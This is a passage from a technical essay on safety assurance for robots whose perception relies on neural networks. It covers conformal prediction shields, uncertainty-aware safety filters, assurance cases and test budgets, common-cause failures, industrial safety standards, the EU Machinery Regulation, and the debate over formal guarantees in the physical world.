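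It is also an average over the sets of calibration images that the engineers might have drawn. With only ten images, the 80 percent threshold has about a 15 percent chance of being so low that its long-run coverage is under 70 percent. More images make this much less likely.

The sets must contain the robot's true state throughout a run, but successive images are too alike to count as exchangeable examples. Geng and colleagues describe the common workaround, which calibrates each time step separately across many runs and divides the permitted failure probability among the steps. For 95 percent confidence over 30 steps, each step needs 99.83 percent confidence, which takes at least 599 recorded runs. Engineers can instead score each run by its largest error, for which 19 runs are enough, but a large error at one step then enlarges the sets for every step.

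### Allowing only what is safe in every listed state

A shield removes actions that are too risky according to a model. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build one in two stages. They first assume that the robot always knows its true state. For each state and action, a model checker computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of further steps if the robot acts as safely as possible after that action. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most a chosen limit, λ.

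They then replace the true state with a prediction set and allow an action only if the first shield allows it in every state of the set. Suppose the warehouse shield allows RUN, SLOW and STOP when the aisle is clear, SLOW and STOP when a person is far, and only STOP when a person is near. The robot may then choose SLOW or STOP with the 80 percent set in the example, "clear or far", but only STOP with the 90 percent set.

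STOP is on all three lists, so the warehouse robot always has an allowed action. A taxiing aircraft that can only steer left, steer right or go straight may have none. If it is at the far left edge and pointing left, it has to turn right. If it is in the same place but pointing right, turning further right takes it past the heading limit. If the set contains both states, no action is safe in both, which Scarbro and colleagues call being stuck.

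### The taxiing robot

They tested the method on a version of the taxiing problem in which a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot4, took the aircraft's place on a simulated taxiway. They collected 5,500 camera images with the robot in random positions, and used 60 percent to train a network and 15 percent (825 images) to calibrate it. The network had to distinguish the same 15 combinations of position and heading as in the earlier taxiing model. They used coverages of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995, and risk limits λ of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

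A confusion matrix counted, for each true state, how often the network produced each set of possible states. PRISM then computed the probabilities that the shielded robot would fail, get stuck or complete up to 30 steps. The comparison system used the network's single best answer with the first shield, so it always had an allowed action.

Higher coverage made failure less likely and getting stuck more likely. At 0.95 coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and completed the run more often than the comparison system. At 0.99 and 0.995, it was so likely to get stuck that it completed the run less often. A stricter risk limit had a similar effect because it left more sets without an allowed action.

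The fall in failures overstates the improvement in safety, because a run ends when the robot gets stuck, and a robot that gets stuck early has few chances to fail. Scarbro and colleagues give this as the reason for the low failure rates at high coverage. Robots can get stuck in most runs even when few steps leave no allowed action. If each step had an independent 5 percent chance of leaving none, 79 percent of 30-step runs would end with the robot stuck.

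The calibration set was also small for so many states. With 825 images, the threshold for 0.995 is the fourth-highest score, so it depends on a few unusual images. Each state had about 55 images on average, too few for a separate 99 percent guarantee in each state.

### A theorem for perfect perception

For a robot that always knows its true state, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. An allowed action leads directly to an unsafe state with probability at most λ, so the robot stays safe at each step with probability at least 1 − λ. If it always has another allowed action, it stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − λ)ⁿ.

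| Risk limit λ | Bound for 10 steps | Bound for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.972 | 0.99998 |
| 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.958 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.260 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

At the strictest limit λ in the study, 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that the robot will fail in at most 95.8 percent of 30-step runs, which is almost no information. A limit of 0.001 would lower this bound to a useful 3 percent. But 30 steps last only three seconds at ten decisions a second, and keeping the bound at 3 percent for an hour would require a λ below one in a million.

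The bound doesn't include the number of steps the shield looks ahead, because the shield evaluates each action as if the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose a shortcut has a 10 percent risk and a safe route is always available. The shield allows the shortcut because the robot could take the safe route from then on. At the next step it allows the shortcut again for the same reason, however far it looks ahead. Scarbro and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that no better bound holds for every system.

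The taxiing robot couldn't have used a much smaller λ. In the published model, every steering command has a 10 percent chance of being replaced by one of the other two. When the robot is at the far left edge and pointing left, only a right turn keeps it on the taxiway, so even with perfect perception it leaves the taxiway at least 10 percent of the time. With λ below 0.1, no action would be allowed in this state. When the robot is on the centre line and pointing straight, even the best command carries a risk of at least 0.5 percent over two decisions. A shield with λ = 0.001 that looked two decisions ahead would therefore keep the robot from starting.

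The theorem also assumes that the robot always has an allowed action, but the shield itself can lead it to a state where it has none. With λ = 0.1, suppose an action leads with probability 0.95 to a state where every further action has a risk of 10.5 percent, and otherwise to safety. Its total risk is 0.95 × 0.105, just under 10 percent, so the shield allows it. The robot then ends up with no allowed action 95 percent of the time. Earlier shields avoided this by comparing each action with the safest one available in the same state, so at least one action is always allowed. However, they give no overall guarantee, because even the safest action may be very dangerous.

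### The shield changes what the camera sees

Scarbro and colleagues don't claim that the theorem holds for a robot with imperfect perception, or even that each allowed action keeps the risk below λ with the chosen coverage. The coverage holds for images like those used in calibration, but a shielded robot goes to different places and spends its time differently, so the images it captures may differ.

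For example, suppose 10 percent of the warehouse calibration images come from beside the loading doors, where glare reduces coverage to 60 percent, compared with 99 percent elsewhere. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 95 percent. The glare also makes the sets larger, so the shield slows the robot beside the doors, and the robot records a larger share of its images there. If that share rises to 40 percent, overall coverage falls to about 83 percent, although neither the network nor the building has changed.

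Scarbro and colleagues propose repeating the calibration. Engineers would build the shield from the first set of images, run the shielded robot in simulation to collect new ones, recalibrate with those, and repeat the process. Whether this helps is left to future work. The process might not converge, because each recalibration changes the shield and therefore the images the robot collects. Even if it did, the guarantee would cover one action at a time and assume perfect perception afterwards.

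### Calibrating on whole rooms

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by making the guarantee independent of the robot's route. Their robot avoids furniture, and its network draws a three-dimensional box around each obstacle. They calibrate on whole rooms instead of single images. A room's score is the smallest enlargement, applied to every box, that makes the boxes together cover all the obstacles from every viewpoint. If the robot enlarges its boxes by the calibrated amount in a new room of the same kind, they cover all the obstacles with the chosen probability, whichever route it takes. If its planner never enters occupied space, the robot avoids collisions with the same probability.

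The enlarged boxes can block most of a room at first. As the robot moves, it treats as blocked only the space that the boxes have covered in every view so far, which quickly frees floor space. This is valid because the guarantee covers all viewpoints in a room at once. Combining the taxiing robot's prediction sets in the same way would be unsafe, because each set has its own 5 percent chance of missing the true state, and a state wrongly excluded once would stay excluded.

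Dixit and colleagues tested the system in 100 new simulated rooms with one to five chairs. The share of rooms in which it mistook an obstacle for free space stayed below every limit they set. A version they calibrated on the average over viewpoints exceeded every limit, which is good evidence that the robot's own movements matter. They also tested a four-legged robot among 30 arrangements of real chairs. Across their experiments, they report up to 40 percent better safety than the alternatives.

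The guarantee assumes that new rooms resemble the calibration rooms, that nothing in them moves, and that the robot knows where it is. "Every viewpoint" means a fixed sample of positions, since nobody can check them all. The number of calibration rooms also limits how strong the guarantee can be. With 400 rooms, the size of one example data set in the paper, even the worst room's score supports at most 98.9 percent coverage at the paper's 99 percent confidence level. That allows a collision in about one room in 87. In the warehouse, the method could help with shelves and pallets but doesn't cover people walking around.

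### Bounds that vary with the state

When perception reports a number, such as a distance, conformal prediction produces an error bound instead of a set. A single bound for all situations must be wide enough for the worst one. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a separate bound for each region of the state space. If the warehouse detector's distances are accurate to within 0.1 m for people closer than 5 m and to within 0.8 m beyond that, the robot no longer has to add 0.8 m to every trip distance.

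The follow-up by Geng and colleagues uses a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, to choose the regions and divide the permitted error among them. A reachability tool then combines the bounds with the equations of motion and computes everywhere the robot might go. If the robot could be in several regions, the tool must follow each case separately, so the researchers merge cases that overlap. On a simulated car that uses a camera to climb a hill and on a tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR, the computed sets were considerably smaller than with bounds that vary only with time.

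This analysis is done before the robot runs, for a fixed controller and with recorded runs of that controller. If engineers later add a shield, the runs change and the bounds must be recomputed from new data.

### Safety filters and unfamiliar images

Error bounds can also limit the robot's commands directly. A control barrier function measures how far the robot is from danger, and a filter built on it blocks commands that would use up this margin too quickly. Suppose the warehouse robot must stay 0.5 m from a shelf, and the filter allows 1 m/s for each metre of remaining room. At an estimated distance of 1.5 m, the robot may drive at up to 1.0 m/s. If the estimate can be 0.3 m too long, the filter must use 1.2 m instead and allow only 0.7 m/s.

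In 2021, Dean and colleagues proved that such a filter keeps a robot safe if the error bound always holds. Yang and colleagues extended the approach to random sensor noise in 2023 by taking the bounds from conformal prediction. In *ATOM-CBF* (2025), Yun and Azizan point out that both depend on bounds from familiar data, and that the real error can be far larger on an image unlike any in the training set.

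Their filter therefore enlarges the margin when a monitor flags an unfamiliar input. They try two monitors. One, a deep ensemble, runs several networks with the same design but different random starting values and measures how much their outputs differ. The other, SCOD, uses only one network and compares the new input with a compressed summary of the training data. During calibration, Yun and Azizan find the largest ratio of actual error to the monitor's score. While the robot runs, the filter multiplies each new score by this ratio to get the margin. If the score doubles in the shelf example, the margin grows from 0.3 to 0.6 m and the speed limit falls to 0.4 m/s.

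They trained a LiDAR network for a simulated racing car on small round obstacles, then tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars, with 1,000 runs for each filter:

| Filter and obstacles | Reached the goal | Deadlock | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter, familiar obstacles | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed filter, unfamiliar obstacles | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD, unfamiliar obstacles | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
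| ATOM-CBF with ensemble, unfamiliar obstacles | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera faced an unfamiliar cube in fog. It collided in 97 percent of runs using the fixed filter and in none of 100 runs using either version of ATOM-CBF.

On the racing car, the ensemble separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly, but it gave a worse result than the less accurate monitor. Its score rose so steeply on unfamiliar inputs that two thirds of the runs ended in deadlock. A monitor for this purpose has to produce scores in proportion to the error, which is harder than flagging unfamiliar inputs.

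The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. With SCOD, the margin covered the true distance in only 21 percent of cases, so the car avoided the obstacle for reasons other than a valid error bound. The experiment also had only one obstacle, which was stationary. Before calculating the ratio, Yun and Azizan discard calibration examples with unusual scores, including those where the network is wrong but the monitor detects nothing unusual. When they kept these examples, deadlocks rose from 3.9 to 71.7 percent. Discarding them makes the filter usable, but it also removes cases such as a person in a grey jacket whom the network confidently misses. They accordingly claim empirical safety and no formal guarantee.

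### Using earlier images

The taxiing robot builds each prediction set from one image, without using the information in earlier images. Shields for partially observed models do use that information. They keep a belief, which is a probability for each state given everything the robot has seen and done, and use it to decide which actions to allow. If a person was 8 m away a moment ago, the belief assigns almost no probability to an empty aisle, even if the latest image looks empty.

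Updating a belief requires the probability of each observation in each state, which Scarbro and colleagues regard as infeasible for camera images. One method needs to know only which observations are possible in each state, but with a learned detector, every observation may be possible in every state. Scarbro and colleagues also object that existing shields of this type aim to avoid failure forever with probability one. Many robots can't meet that requirement, because even a tiny risk at each step eventually leads to a failure.

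### When no action is allowed

Scarbro and colleagues list several things a stuck robot might do, such as taking another image, going straight, halting or calling an operator, but don't study them. Taking another image helps if the doubt came from a passing reflection, but probably not if it came from low sun.

Halting is the usual choice, but it can make a robot close to useless. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) describes a monitor for robots that people steer by brain signals. On recorded signals, the decoder, which translates the signals into commands, chose the right one of four commands in only 27 to 46 percent of trials. The monitor halted the robot in 52 to 71 percent of trials, and its decision to halt or continue was right in 94 to 97 percent. That is a good result with such a poor decoder, but most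 of a user's commands would produce no movement.

Stopping can also be dangerous, as the earlier study by Kim and colleagues shows with a simulated car that meets obstacles on black ice. At 10 m/s, the car needs at least 5 m to stop on the dry road and 20 m on the ice. Four safety filters failed in 62 to 78 percent of 100 trials when braking was the only fallback. The filter that Kim and colleagues propose, which could choose to brake, change lanes to either side or continue, had no failures.

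In the simulated hospital, stretchers fill the width of a corridor and move at 3.0 m/s. The robot can't stay where it is, and its top speed of 2.85 m/s is too slow to outrun them, so it has to turn into a side room. The proposed filter, which generates routes into nearby rooms as the robot drives, succeeded in 86 of 100 trials. The best filter with a single fallback, driving back the way the robot came, succeeded in 14.

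A version of the filter that had the same manoeuvres available but always made the smallest change to the planned command succeeded once in 100 trials. According to Kim and colleagues, such a rule tends to keep the robot on its route until too little time or space is left to escape. Their filter chooses the manoeuvre that leaves the widest choice of commands, so it turns aside earlier. If no manoeuvre is predicted to be safe, it uses the one with the largest predicted clearance, but safety is not guaranteed.

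These predictions need a valid map of the free space, so a robot that is stuck because its detector may be unreliable needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the detector. The designers can also make the shield treat places where stopping is dangerous, such as a forklift route or an emergency exit, as unsafe states whenever the robot might get stuck there. The shield then keeps the robot from entering them unless it is likely to get out again. If the warehouse robot still gets stuck on a forklift route, it could leave at 0.5 m/s using only its laser scanner, as long as the scanner shows at least 1.04 m of free floor between the robot and anything that might be a person. If there is less room, it has to stay put, switch on a warning light and call an operator.

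## Building the assurance argument from proofs and statistics

An assurance case combines evidence, such as proofs and test results, in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The warehouse robot needs one because no single proof or test shows that it is safe enough to deploy. For example, the distance proof doesn't cover how often the detector misses someone, and testing the detector leaves the brakes unchecked. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims that together imply it below, and evidence at the ends of the branches.

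### The tree for the warehouse robot

The top claim needs a rate and a set of conditions. For example, it could be that the moving robot touches a person less than once per million hours of operation in this warehouse when the ceiling lamps are on and the loading doors are closed. Once per million hours is the upper limit for PL d, the second strictest of the five performance levels in ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of machine control systems.

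| Branch | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | If the detector keeps its contract and the physical limits hold, the robot stops in time | Search of all states of the logic, distance proof, monitor derived from the proved model | A delay the proof doesn't allow for, an error in code outside the proof |
| Measured | The detector breaks its contract in at most one approach in 100,000 | Recordings of complete approaches | Test approaches that are too alike or unlike real ones, a new version of the network |
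| Monitored | The robot slows or stops when the stated conditions end | Tests of the light sensor, the image time stamps and the brake check | A change that the monitors miss or notice too late |
| Assumed | Nobody moves towards the robot faster than 1.6 m/s | Site rules, measurements of walking speed | Someone runs |

Each condition in the theorem must appear as a claim in another branch of the argument. The distance proof assumes a reaction time of 0.2 s, so something must check the age of every image. It also assumes braking at 1.5 m/s², so the site needs a brake test at the start of each shift. Engineers can find gaps in the case by going through the theorem line by line and looking for conditions that no other branch supports.

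All the branches share the limit of one contact per million hours, and violations of a single assumption can exceed it. Suppose someone runs at a robot once in 10,000 hours, and one run in ten ends in contact before the robot has stopped. That is ten contacts per million hours, ten times the limit, even if the detector never misses anyone. More testing of the detector wouldn't lower this rate, so the site would have to stop people from running or the engineers would have to lower the robot's speed.

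### The cost of testing alone

The simplest way to support the top claim would be to run the robot and see whether any contacts occur. The 3/n limit for error-free images also applies to contact-free hours. If contacts occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3.

For a rate of one in a million hours, n must be 3 million hours. One robot working day and night would need 342 years, and a hundred robots would need about three and a half years. A single contact during the test raises the requirement to 4.74 million hours, or 541 robot-years.

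Road vehicles have the same problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Fulton and colleagues cite this study when they call a purely statistical approach to certification intractable.

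They consider it an even greater problem that a small change to the system would require complete recertification. They cite the fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX and of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a modified system is still safe. If the warehouse operator updates the network every three months, a hundred robots collect only 219,000 hours with each version. If no contact occurs in that time, the data support an upper limit of about 14 contacts per million hours.

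### How the proof narrows the tests

According to the theorem, the robot stops too late only if the detector violates its contract or an assumed physical limit doesn't hold. Hours in an empty aisle therefore provide no evidence of how often the detector misses people. The useful tests are those where a person approaches and would reach the moving robot if it didn't stop.

Suppose the site's records contain one such approach for every ten hours of operation. A million hours then contain 100,000 of them, so the detector may break its contract in at most one approach in 100,000. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 300,000 approaches without a breach. If engineers stage one a minute, the test takes 5,000 hours instead of 3 million, and ten robots could finish it in three weeks.

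Much of this saving comes from staging the approaches, but the proof justifies leaving out everything else. The proof also determines what to record, namely the longest run of missed frames and the largest error in the estimated distance.

When the network changes, the engineers have to repeat only the measured branch, because the proof doesn't refer to the network. They can replay recorded approaches through the new version, as long as its reports would have led the robot along much the same path. If the brakes change, the engineers recalculate the trip distance, but they test again only if the detector has to find people from farther away.

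The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the staged approaches resemble real ones. Twenty volunteers who walk towards the robot 15,000 times each, in the same clothes, provide far fewer than 300,000 independent samples. Volunteers also know that a robot is there, while a worker carrying a tall box may not. The assumed rate of one approach in ten hours needs evidence too. If the actual rate is one an hour, the detector has to be ten times as reliable.

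### Two channels that fail together

A second sensor further reduces the testing needed if its failures are independent of the detector's. Suppose the detector breaks its contract in one in 1,000 approaches, and the laser scanner fails to stop the robot in one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both occur in one in a million approaches (0.001 × 0.001). Showing that each sensor's failure rate is at most one in 1,000 takes only 3,000 approaches per sensor without a failure.

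If a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the shared causes alone contribute 0.0001. The remaining failures add 0.0009 × 0.0009, which is less than a millionth. The result is about 0.0001, a hundred times the figure for independent failures. With one approach every ten hours, the rates are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both fail in one approach | Late stops per million hours |
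|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| 1 percent | 0.000011 | 1.1 |
| 10 percent | 0.0001 | 10 |
| All | 0.001 | 100 |

Even a 1 percent share slightly exceeds the limit of one. A camera and a scanner can fail from a common cause in several ways. A black jacket can blend into a dark shelf in the camera image and also absorb the scanner's laser light. A person lying on the floor may be below the scanner's beam and unlike anyone in the detector's training images. A forklift can knock the bracket that holds both sensors.

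Independence is as hard to test as the result it is meant to support. To show that at most 1 percent of the detector's failures also affect the scanner, engineers need about 300 detector failures in which the scanner worked every time. If the detector fails once in 1,000 approaches, collecting 300 failures takes 300,000 approaches, the same number as before. Engineers can collect failures faster by provoking them with bad light or unusual clothing, but provoked failures may have different causes from natural ones.

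In practice, engineers argue for independence mainly from the design. ISO 13849-1 contains a checklist for this, with points for measures such as separating the wiring and using different technologies, and a two-channel system needs at least 65 of 100 points. It helps with problems such as a shared power supply or an overheated cabinet, but it was not made to estimate how many jackets neither a camera nor a laser would detect.

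### Evidence that accumulates during use

Contacts are too rare to serve as a warning. A hundred robots that just meet the target would together cause one contact every 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months, so the operator needs to track a more frequent event.

Or's definition of a silent failure is one candidate. The system fails silently if it permits an action that the true situation doesn't allow, or if it permits an action without sufficient evidence that the action is safe. The second condition counts lucky outcomes as failures, such as when the warehouse robot passes a blocked view at full speed and nobody happens to be there.

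If this happens once in 1,000 robot-hours, a hundred robots will produce about a hundred cases in six weeks, enough to notice if the rate doubles. At the target rate, we would expect only 0.1 contacts in the same period. Or proposes keeping a record of each decision that includes the observations, the proposed action, the estimated state, the active constraints, the evidence, the decision itself and any fallback. With this record and the network version, an investigator can reconstruct why the robot kept driving.

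Counting disagreements between the sensors is also useful. Whenever the scanner stops the robot for a person the detector missed, the operator learns of a detector failure without running a separate test. But when both sensors miss a person, the log has no record of it unless the robot makes contact, so this method can't reveal the common causes of failure that matter most.

### A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

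The University of York's method for building the measured branch is called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). It has six stages:

1. Define the role of the learned component in the system.
2. Derive its safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system.
3. Justify the data.
4. Justify the training.
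5. Verify the trained model.
6. Check that it still meets its requirements once it runs inside the system.

Each stage of AMLAS comes with a template for the corresponding part of the argument. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a complete safety case for a learned component. SMIRK is an experimental emergency braking system for cars. A radar finds an object ahead, and an image network from the YOLO family then decides whether it is a pedestrian. A further check rejects images unlike the training data. Borg and colleagues published both the software and the argument for other researchers to inspect.

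One of the requirements resembles the warehouse contract. It allows the detector to miss a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one of five consecutive images, taken at ten per second, and must hold for 99 percent of such sequences. This is better than a requirement on single frames because it limits how misses cluster, but it is still far too weak for the warehouse. If just a tenth of the remaining 1 percent led to a run of misses long enough to break the warehouse contract, this would happen in one sequence in 1,000, a hundred times the permitted rate per approach.

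The response to unfamiliar images also depends on the vehicle. SMIRK doesn't brake when its check rejects an image, because a human driver remains responsible and needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. In a warehouse robot without a driver, the same rule would let the robot keep driving when its detector was least reliable. Engineers who reuse the component therefore have to write a new assurance argument, even if they don't change the code.

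The case is valuable mainly as a worked example. All the images come from a simulator, and the operating conditions are deliberately minimal. The case supports the claim that the detector meets its requirements in the simulated scenes. Using it for a real car would require another branch of the argument to show that the simulator results carry over to real streets.

### What the standards cover

Standards for industrial robots focus on the safety function and leave open how a network could perform it. A new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for these robots and their installation, came out in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the earlier edition required PL d for safety functions in general, while the new one sets a default level for each function. The default is PL d for a protective stop, such as one triggered when a sensor detects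 a person. A designer can choose another level based on a more comprehensive risk assessment.

The main changes that ISO (2025) lists for Part 1 include cybersecurity and a new classification of robots, but not machine learning. The standard applies to workplaces closed to the public, where only working adults may enter. A driverless transport vehicle such as the warehouse robot falls mainly under a different standard, ISO 3691-4.

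The mismatch between neural networks and safety standards is clearer in ISO 13849-1. Its performance levels limit the rate of dangerous hardware failures, but for design errors, including software errors, it prescribes careful development methods instead of a rate. A detector's failure to detect a person fits neither category, because the hardware works and the programmers may have made no mistake. The detector still misses people at some rate, which can be estimated only from data.

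Huang and colleagues present their two-board system as a path towards PL d and Category 3. In a Category 3 architecture, a single fault must not disable the safety function, so they assume one fault at a time. Because the second board doesn't help when perception misses a person, an assessor would also need the measured branch of the argument.

Existing guidance on AI in safety functions doesn't yet set requirements. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (January 2024) covers three situations: AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The first applies to a robot that relies on its detector to stop, and the second applies to a robot whose scanner can override the learned planner.

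The technical report contains no requirements that an assessor could check. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply them. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 (requirements) and Part 2 (guidance) in May 2024. Part 3 (examples of application) had reached the committee draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, comes closest to the tree for the warehouse robot. It requires the developer to write a safety case, lists topics the case has to address, and calls for indicators that show during use whether the case's claims still hold. It doesn't prescribe a technology or a number of test miles. It can therefore accommodate a learned detector, but the quality of the safety case depends heavily on the people who write and review it.

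### The EU Machinery Regulation

In Europe, part of this becomes law on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Some older documents give 14 January, but a table of corrections from IBF Solutions and *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page from BAuA, the German federal institute for occupational safety, both give the later date. The new edition of ISO 10218 gained legal recognition under the old directive in September 2026, so until the regulation replaces that directive, manufacturers who follow the standard can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

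The European Union sets several requirements in the regulation that affect the warehouse robot:

- Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
- The machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

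The regulation also requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and movement space and to be correctable at all times. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. This record is close to the one Or proposes.

If a missed person counts as an error in the logic, the rule about errors, taken literally, would exclude every detector. Under the regulation, however, when the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the design must approach it as far as possible. An assurance case with a stated rate is a reasonable way to show how close a robot comes to the objective, though the regulation doesn't name an acceptable rate.

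The assessment procedure also depends on the network's role. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the strictest category, Annex I Part A, includes safety components and embedded safety systems that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, must be involved for these products.

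A warehouse robot that relies on its camera detector to stop for people may therefore need an outside assessor. A robot that uses the detector only for planning and a conventional scanner to stop for people would probably avoid this requirement, so manufacturers have both a legal and a technical reason to keep the detector out of the safety function.

It is unclear whether a network that no longer learns after installation counts as self-evolving. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that it may, because training has already enabled it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek (2025) expects most machine-learning components to fall under the stricter rules, even reinforcement learning systems that are frozen after training. Intertek sells certification services, so it has an interest in a broad reading. A narrow reading would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving",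 but it would exempt most of the detectors in this field, whose failures don't depend on whether they keep learning.

The European Commission's guide to the regulation should clarify the point, though it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters of the Commission's guide, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat restraints, were available in November 2026. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. In a *Joint industry position*, manufacturers had asked for at least 24 more months before the assessment rules for AI systems apply.

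More detailed requirements should apply by 2 August 2028. Until July 2026, a learned safety component in a machine could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. The EU then moved machinery to a separate part of the AI Act, so most of the Act's technical requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

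*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of an affected product. It stresses that the general safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. Between January 2027 and August 2028, a manufacturer may therefore have to meet those requirements with few AI-specific rules to follow. The manufacturer may use standards written for the AI Act as a substitute, where they exist.

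### Can anyone guarantee safety in the physical world?

Some researchers want to extend proofs well beyond the safety logic and the brakes. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues propose that a safety guarantee for an AI system should have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The co-authors include Seshia, who earlier advised specifying whole systems instead of learned components, and Barrett, who worked on the study of the braking car.

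Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that tests can't cover every situation a capable system might meet, whereas a proof covers every situation in the world model it relies on. That model can allow a range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. They accept that any guarantee is only as good as the world model, and they rank world models by how much confidence each deserves.

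In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that this dependence rules out strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols and can't establish that they match a real machine and its surroundings. For the threats that matter most, such as harm through biology or human behaviour, he argues that nobody has detailed enough models, or could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use them. He also points out that a proof about a physical device stays valid only if someone keeps inspecting the device to make sure it still matches the model.

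The warehouse robot shows that the need for detail varies greatly. The distance proof needs no model of human behaviour beyond a maximum speed. Engineers can measure braking and reaction time, add a margin, and repeat the measurements every shift. The assumptions can still fail, as the runner example shows, but there are few of them and each has a physical meaning. Dickson's demand for inspection is justified and practical here.

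His objection is much stronger for perception. A world model that includes the camera would have to describe every appearance of a person under every kind of light, which neither exact scene models nor learned image generators can yet do. Allowing a range of outcomes doesn't help either, because a range wide enough to be sure of including the real outcome would be as useless for proving safety as the abstraction that permits everything. For now, the evidence about perception has to come from the measured branch of the argument.

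Defenders of proofs can answer that a model needn't be right from the start if the robot keeps checking it. Fulton and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that a system should state its modelling assumptions explicitly and test them continually while it runs. If the model's predictions are wrong, the system should look for the cause, build a better model and derive new control rules with a new proof.

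Fulton and colleagues tried a version of this on the Atari game Road Runner. FOSSIL+ is given the available actions but has to learn their effects. The resulting safety rules were far better than those based on the original assumptions, although they describe the experiments as exploratory. A simpler remedy, penalising the program whenever it proposed an unsafe action, lowered its performance and didn't steer it away from unsafe states.

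Checking the model against measurements while the robot runs works best for motion, because every metre the robot drives tests the model. If the floor is slippery, the wheels turn faster than the robot moves, and the software can detect the difference. If the camera misses a person, the software finds no mismatch, because the robot predicted an empty aisle and the camera appears to confirm it. The error becomes visible only if another sensor detects the person or the robot touches them.
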